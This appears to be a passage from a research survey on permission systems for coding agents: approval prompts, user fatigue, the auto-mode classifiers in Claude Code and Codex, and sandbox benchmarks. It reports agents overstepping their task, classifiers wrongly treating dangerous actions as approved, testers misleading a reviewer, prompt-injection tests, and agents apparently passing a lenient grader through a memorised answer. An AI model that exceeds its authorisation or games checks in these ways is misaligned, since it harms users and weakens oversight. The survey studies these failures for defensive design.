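An answer to one prompt can also apply to later ones. In Claude Code, a plain "yes" covers a single action, and a broader approval of file edits lasts until the session ends. If the developer chooses not to be asked again about a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to every later session in that repository. According to OpenAI (2026), Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session.

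A permanent approval is an allowlist entry that someone adds in the middle of other work. If a developer permanently approves the command that runs the tests, the approval also covers every future version of the test files, because the rule matches the command's text.

Claude Code offers a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. Users can still write broader rules themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with rules.

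*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One person had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* advises against any lasting approval for actions that cross a sandbox's boundary: "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control." Its example is the file that sets up the developer's shell. The agent may have a good reason to edit this file once, but if the approval were saved, a planted instruction could later cause the agent to add harmful code to the file. Requiring a new approval every time means more prompts, unless the agent seldom needs to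 cross the boundary.

### How carefully people decide

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't accept everything it proposes.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a setting in which a model reviews actions in place of the user. The table is calculated from the totals Anthropic published.

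| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains part of this drop, though Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned people to longer sessions at random. But fatigue can't be the whole problem, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early on.

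The testers had none of their own files at stake, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment doesn't show how people or the classifier would handle an ordinary command that runs a tampered test. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier each blocked in the same sessions. It had an interest in the result, since it built the classifier and published the study when it made auto mode the default. These limits probably don't explain the whole gap, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work.

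Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People did much better in an experiment unconnected with the vendors. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these actions. The small number of prompts and their plain-language descriptions may have helped.

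Another group in Yan's study, who first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, blocked only 39.6% of the excess actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions that these rules sent back to them. So writing rules in advance gives little protection if most of the rules only postpone the decision.

Developers also admit to approving actions without much care. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since the figure was 70% among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among the rest.

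Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Let the Agent Do It?* that, of 107 practitioners, 47.7% said they read approval requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a harness shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. This is another argument against turning approvals into permanent rules.

Both surveys rely on what volunteers said about themselves. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) instead measured how 400 people behaved in 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. Their approval rate for these changes rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, while approval of changes by human authors fell in the same repositories. These results show a similar habit in real work, though reviewing code isn't the same as approving commands.

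### How Claude Code's classifier decides

According to Anthropic, auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules first, but ignores "allow" rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. File edits inside the project need no review, because the developer can inspect them later through version control. Most other actions, including most shell commands, go to the classifier.

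Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Like AgentBouncer's arbiter, it doesn't receive tool outputs. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to make a bad decision. A quick first pass gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If that answer is to block, a second pass reasons through the case and makes the final decision.

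| What Anthropic measured | Sample | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, in real use by its staff | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond the user's request that the classifier missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out that it missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes most of the wrong blocks but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is based on few cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. These tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the classifier now runs on Sonnet 5 by default.

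In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. It could make the same mistake with "Ship the fix". The classifier blocks releases to live servers unless the user's request authorises them, so it would have to decide whether "Ship the fix" authorises a release.

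A tampered test is harder to catch. If the agent wrote the harmful code during the session, the code is in its tool calls, and the classifier has instructions to evaluate it. If the code was already in the repository, the classifier may receive only the command that runs the tests. In the Caper experiments, 62.7% of the tasks with hidden harm ended in damage under auto mode, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier. Wu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the percentages may differ with Anthropic's models, but those models would lack the same information.

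When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user to decide. So when a block is wrong, Claude usually has to retry only once.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a safety firm, wrote synthetic attacks, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded even with permission checks turned off, so this test provides little evidence of how much protection the classifier adds.

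### Codex's separate settings for limits and questions

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two Codex settings that users can combine in different ways. The sandbox mode sets what the agent can do, and the approval policy sets when it must ask for approval.

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | On request | The agent reads files and asks before doing anything else |
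| Read-only | Never | The agent can only read files |
| Workspace writable | On request | It edits and runs commands in the workspace, and asks before editing elsewhere or using the network |
| Workspace writable | Never | It works within the same limits and can't ask to exceed them |
| Full access | Never | It has neither limits nor prompts |

"Never" doesn't have to mean unrestricted access, because the sandbox's limits still apply. A more detailed policy can keep some kinds of prompt and automatically reject others.

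A third setting determines who answers approval requests. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a reviewer agent can answer them instead of the user, without changing the sandbox or the approval policy. The reviewer sees only actions that already need approval, and if a review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three, so the user had to answer three questions instead of 720.

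In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee, because testers misled it into approving commands. It also doesn't review actions that stay inside the sandbox, even harmful ones.

### Choosing who has the last word

Wang and colleagues argue that people must remain part of these decisions because a request rarely states everything the user wants, and an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate a model that judges it. They add that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 products relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. This last argument is much weaker now that Claude Code starts in auto mode. The argument about incomplete requests still holds, since a model can't know what the user left out. But answering dozens of prompts about routine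 commands is a poor use of the developer's knowledge, and the evidence suggests that people do it badly.

A classifier is a better default for those routine decisions. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and in Anthropic's study it stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. However, Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

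In NVIDIA's approach, an organisation first blocks access to its most sensitive files, and no user can override this by approving a request. The agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files, and a short list permits other access it is known to need. Anything else requires a new approval each time. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 proposed permission systems, also favours deterministic enforcement and less work for users, but found no verification that enforcement worked in any of the 21.

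The boundary should come first because it covers scripts as well as commands and leaves far fewer requests to approve or deny, as OpenAI's figures show. A classifier can then decide most requests to cross the boundary, and a person can decide the few that affect customers or can't be undone. Nobody has yet tested whether developers decide well when prompts are this rare, and the testers' poor results early in their sessions suggest that fewer prompts may not be enough for good decisions.

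The developer should keep the decision about "deploy". If a broker publishes the versions the developer approves, its prompt should list the version and the changes customers would receive, as well as the command.

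## How much work is lost when the limits are enforced?

Any limit on an agent can also block work that the developer wants done. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Permission Denied* using Boundary-Bench, a tool that adds operating-system limits to existing test tasks. They applied it to the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, such as building the SQLite database from source or recovering lost changes in a Git repository. A program grades each result.

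The experiment covered twelve pairs of a model and a harness, such as Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code. Each pair tried every task three times in each of three settings, for a total of 9,612 runs.

| Setting | Account | Writable files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Root | All | Unrestricted |
| Non-root | An ordinary user without sudo | Whatever that user may write | Unrestricted |
| Strict | The same, with no way to gain privileges | The workspace, temporary directories and the harness's own directories | 205 approved domains |

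The approved domains are mostly code hosts and package registries, adapted from the default list for Claude Code's cloud version. Davidovich and colleagues didn't add domains that particular tasks needed. Before each run, they tried forbidden operations and possible bypasses, and discarded the machine if any limit failed. The agents received no explanation of the limits, and when the system refused an action, they got the same error any other program would get.

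### What each pair lost

The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded. The last two columns compare the strict setting with the open one.

| Model and harness | Open | Non-root | Strict | Points lost | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9 | 72.3 | 74.2 | 9.7 | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 79.0 | 65.2 | 63.3 | 15.7 | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9 | 56.6 | 53.9 | 18.0 | 16.0% |
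| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4 | 60.3 | 55.1 | 18.3 | 21.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 74.9 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 11.6 | 33.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 11.2 | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5 | 68.2 | 65.2 | 12.3 | 34.8% |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3 | 60.3 | 54.7 | 17.6 | 46.9% |
| GLM-5.2, Terminus-2 | 73.4 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 17.6 | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max, Terminus-2 | 56.9 | 45.3 | 40.4 | 16.5 | 34.4% |
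| MiniMax M3, Terminus-2 | 59.6 | 46.8 | 44.2 | 15.4 | 35.8% |
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0 | 73.0 | 74.9 | 7.1 | 167.3% |

In the strict setting, every pair's success rate fell by 7.1 to 18.3 points and its cost rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but by far the largest increase in cost, while GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase in cost and nearly the largest drop in success.

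Each task had only three runs and these losses have no confidence intervals, so the order of the pairs means little. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, is 0.3 points. But all twelve pairs moved in the same direction, which is hard to attribute to chance. The open results also look sound, since GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.9% is close to the 84% to 87% that *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports for the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with different agent software.

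How much work is lost depends on both the model and the harness it runs in. When Davidovich and colleagues ran Grok 4.5 in Codex, it lost 13.9 points instead of 7.1. In the open setting, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate in Grok Build was only 34.5%, and the change of harness lowered it more than the strict limits did.

### How much came with the account

Most of the lost success came from taking away root. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 71.9% in the open setting to 56.6% with an ordinary account, and to 53.9% in the strict setting, which added the other limits. Losing root therefore accounts for 15.3 of the 18.0 points lost. It accounts for less than half of the added cost, since one pass through the tasks cost $13.28 in the open setting, $14.25 with the ordinary account and $15.41 in the strict setting.

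The other pairs show much the same pattern. Averaged over all twelve pairs, the non-root account lowered scores by 12.3 points, and the strict setting's other restrictions lowered them by another 2.0. Four pairs did better in the strict setting than in the non-root one, by less than two points.

A coding agent on a developer's machine normally runs under an ordinary account, so the non-root column is the better starting point for judging how much work would be lost in a sandbox there. The match isn't exact, because many developers can use sudo and the test account couldn't. The results also don't show which of the strict limits caused the remaining losses, because the network, file and extra privilege limits were all applied together.

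### Impossible tasks and faulty graders

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strict limits. To identify them, Davidovich and colleagues first ran each task's official solution in the strict setting, where it still worked for 50 tasks. For another 32, they wrote a new solution that stayed within the limits. Of the remaining seven, six require the agent to write to a protected place, such as the system's program directory, and one needs a file from a site outside the approved domains.

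The table above includes these seven tasks. Without them, the loss ranges from 2.4 points for Grok 4.5 to 13.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. Counting them makes sense when estimating the loss to an organisation that needs such work done, but not when measuring how well an agent copes with limits.

Five graders were also too narrow because they depended on details such as a tool being in the usual system location. In the SQLite task, agents built working programs in the workspace, and the grader failed them all. After Davidovich and colleagues changed the grader to also accept programs in the workspace, success in the strict setting rose from 0% to 80.6%, compared with 97.2% in the open setting. Repairing a second grader raised success on its task from 0% to 19.4%, and the other three repairs did not change the results. The main results use the original graders, which overstates the average loss by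 about one point.

One of the three unchanged tasks called for a working installation of a statistics package. The agents nearly always calculated the right answers, but each one installed the package where only its own script could find it. The grader opened a fresh session, couldn't load the package and rightly failed all 36 runs.

Another grader was too lenient. In the task with the unreachable file, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset, and thirteen runs passed by giving the expected number even though the agents couldn't have downloaded the data. The models may have memorised the answer.

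### Why runs failed and cost more

Davidovich and colleagues sorted the failed runs on the 82 solvable tasks by how long they lasted. They counted a run as a timeout if it used at least 95% of its time limit, as an early stop if it was among the shortest tenth for its task, and as a wrong solution otherwise.

| Setting | Succeeded | Timed out | Wrong solution | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
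| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strict | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

About 59% of the added failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions. The agents rarely gave up. The models in Terminus-2 accounted for most of the extra timeouts, while those in Codex mostly finished in time with a wrong result. Successful runs under the limits used 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens than successful runs of the same task in the open setting.

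To find out why costs rose, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per setting on each of two tasks. When the agent built a compiler, success stayed at 84% but the median cost rose 2.9 times. When it trained an image classifier, success fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. The researchers read all 200 runs under the strict setting and traced the increase almost entirely to workarounds. When the agent couldn't install a tool in the usual way, it rebuilt the tool from source or looked for substitute data.

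The losses were mostly in the 32 tasks whose official solution broke under the limits. On these, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost was 2.59 times as high. On the 50 tasks whose official solution still worked, the success rate went from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be noise, and the average cost rose by 14%.

This suggests that developers can estimate how much work an agent will lose by first running the project's existing build and test scripts inside the sandbox. If the scripts run, the agent will probably lose little. If they don't, installing the missing tools beforehand should save the agent from building its own, though nobody has measured how much of the lost work this would recover.

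### What agents did after a refusal

Davidovich and colleagues had complete records for 2,051 of the 3,204 strict runs. In 675 of these, about a third, the system refused at least one action. Of the 5,800 refusals, 5,250 involved the network, 392 involved privileges and 158 involved files.

Network refusals are the most common kind, partly because of repeated attempts. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network refusals, and one had 171. About 62% of network refusals were for a destination that the proxy had already blocked in the same run. However, package installers retry automatically, so these figures don't show how often the model chose to try again. Refusals that looked final, such as those for writing to a read-only directory, led to no repeated attempts.

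On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, runs with a refusal succeeded 46.7% of the time, and runs without one succeeded 66.2% of the time. The refusals may not have caused the failures, because a hard task can produce more of both. The runs without a refusal also include any in which the agent foresaw a limit and avoided it.

Agents may recover more often when they are told why an action was refused. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested five models and found that adding an explanation to each refusal cut blocked calls from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that agents later completed in a permitted way rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. *MetaPermit* (2026) found a larger effect in 70 simulated attacks on one model. After a refusal, the agent still finished the user's task in 50% of cases when it received an explanation and in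 32.5% when it received a generic message.

Describing the limits in advance doesn't always prevent repeated attempts. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, rewrote the description of its shell tool to explain the sandbox. In its next round of tests, agents still often retried a failed command without asking for the permission it needed. Even so, because Boundary-Bench returns errors without explanation, agents probably lose somewhat more work in its strict setting than they would in a harness that explains its refusals.

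### The cost of a list of permitted programs

Boundary-Bench leaves out the limit that matters most for a rule about "deploy". Davidovich and colleagues describe no list of permitted programs and no non-executable mount. Agents could run whatever they built in the workspace, and many of the researchers' own 32 solutions depend on this. Boundary-Bench therefore does not measure how much work would be lost under a strict program allowlist or write-execute separation. Either would probably lose more work than the strict setting did, because it would block the workarounds that let many runs succeed.

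*ClawGuard* (2026) has the model read the user's request before an OpenClaw agent uses any tools, and write rules for the commands, paths and web domains the task should need. Tool calls that the rules don't settle go to the user. The table shows how much of the unrestricted success rate remained with the rules enforced, averaged over five models.

| Tasks | No approvals | Up to three approvals per task |
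|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| Operating-system tasks | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| Web tasks | 78.5% | 91.7% |
| All | 87.4% | 95.1% |

A few approvals recovered more than half of the loss. But ClawGuard checks tool calls, not the programs that a permitted command then starts, so these figures don't measure how much work would be lost under a rule that also covers helper scripts.

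Li tested a much stricter list with ShellPlan, the checker that runs approved commands without a shell. It allowed 15 inspection commands, with nobody available to approve others. Ten models completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks, compared with 93 without a checker. The six strongest models completed all 36 of their ordinary development tasks, so those tasks can't have needed a compiler or test runner from the shell. The four smaller models accounted for most of the loss, dropping from 33 of 40 tasks to 18. In four of its ten tasks, each model was deliberately asked to use shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, so the overall loss is larger than it would be in ordinary work.

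Li also checked ShellPlan against 60 recorded sessions of agents fixing real software. It accepted 343 of 456 read-only steps in one collection and none of 108 in another, where the agent began every command by changing directory. Across both collections, 198 of the 221 refusals came from two commands, one for changing directory and one for numbering the lines of a file. In Roy's deployment, too, most refusals blocked a whole line of commands because one part was not allowed.

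AgentBouncer avoids such gaps by having a model judge what its rules don't cover. This added 47 seconds per task and didn't measurably reduce success. A developer who prefers a fixed list can find many of its gaps by checking the list against past sessions before enforcing it.
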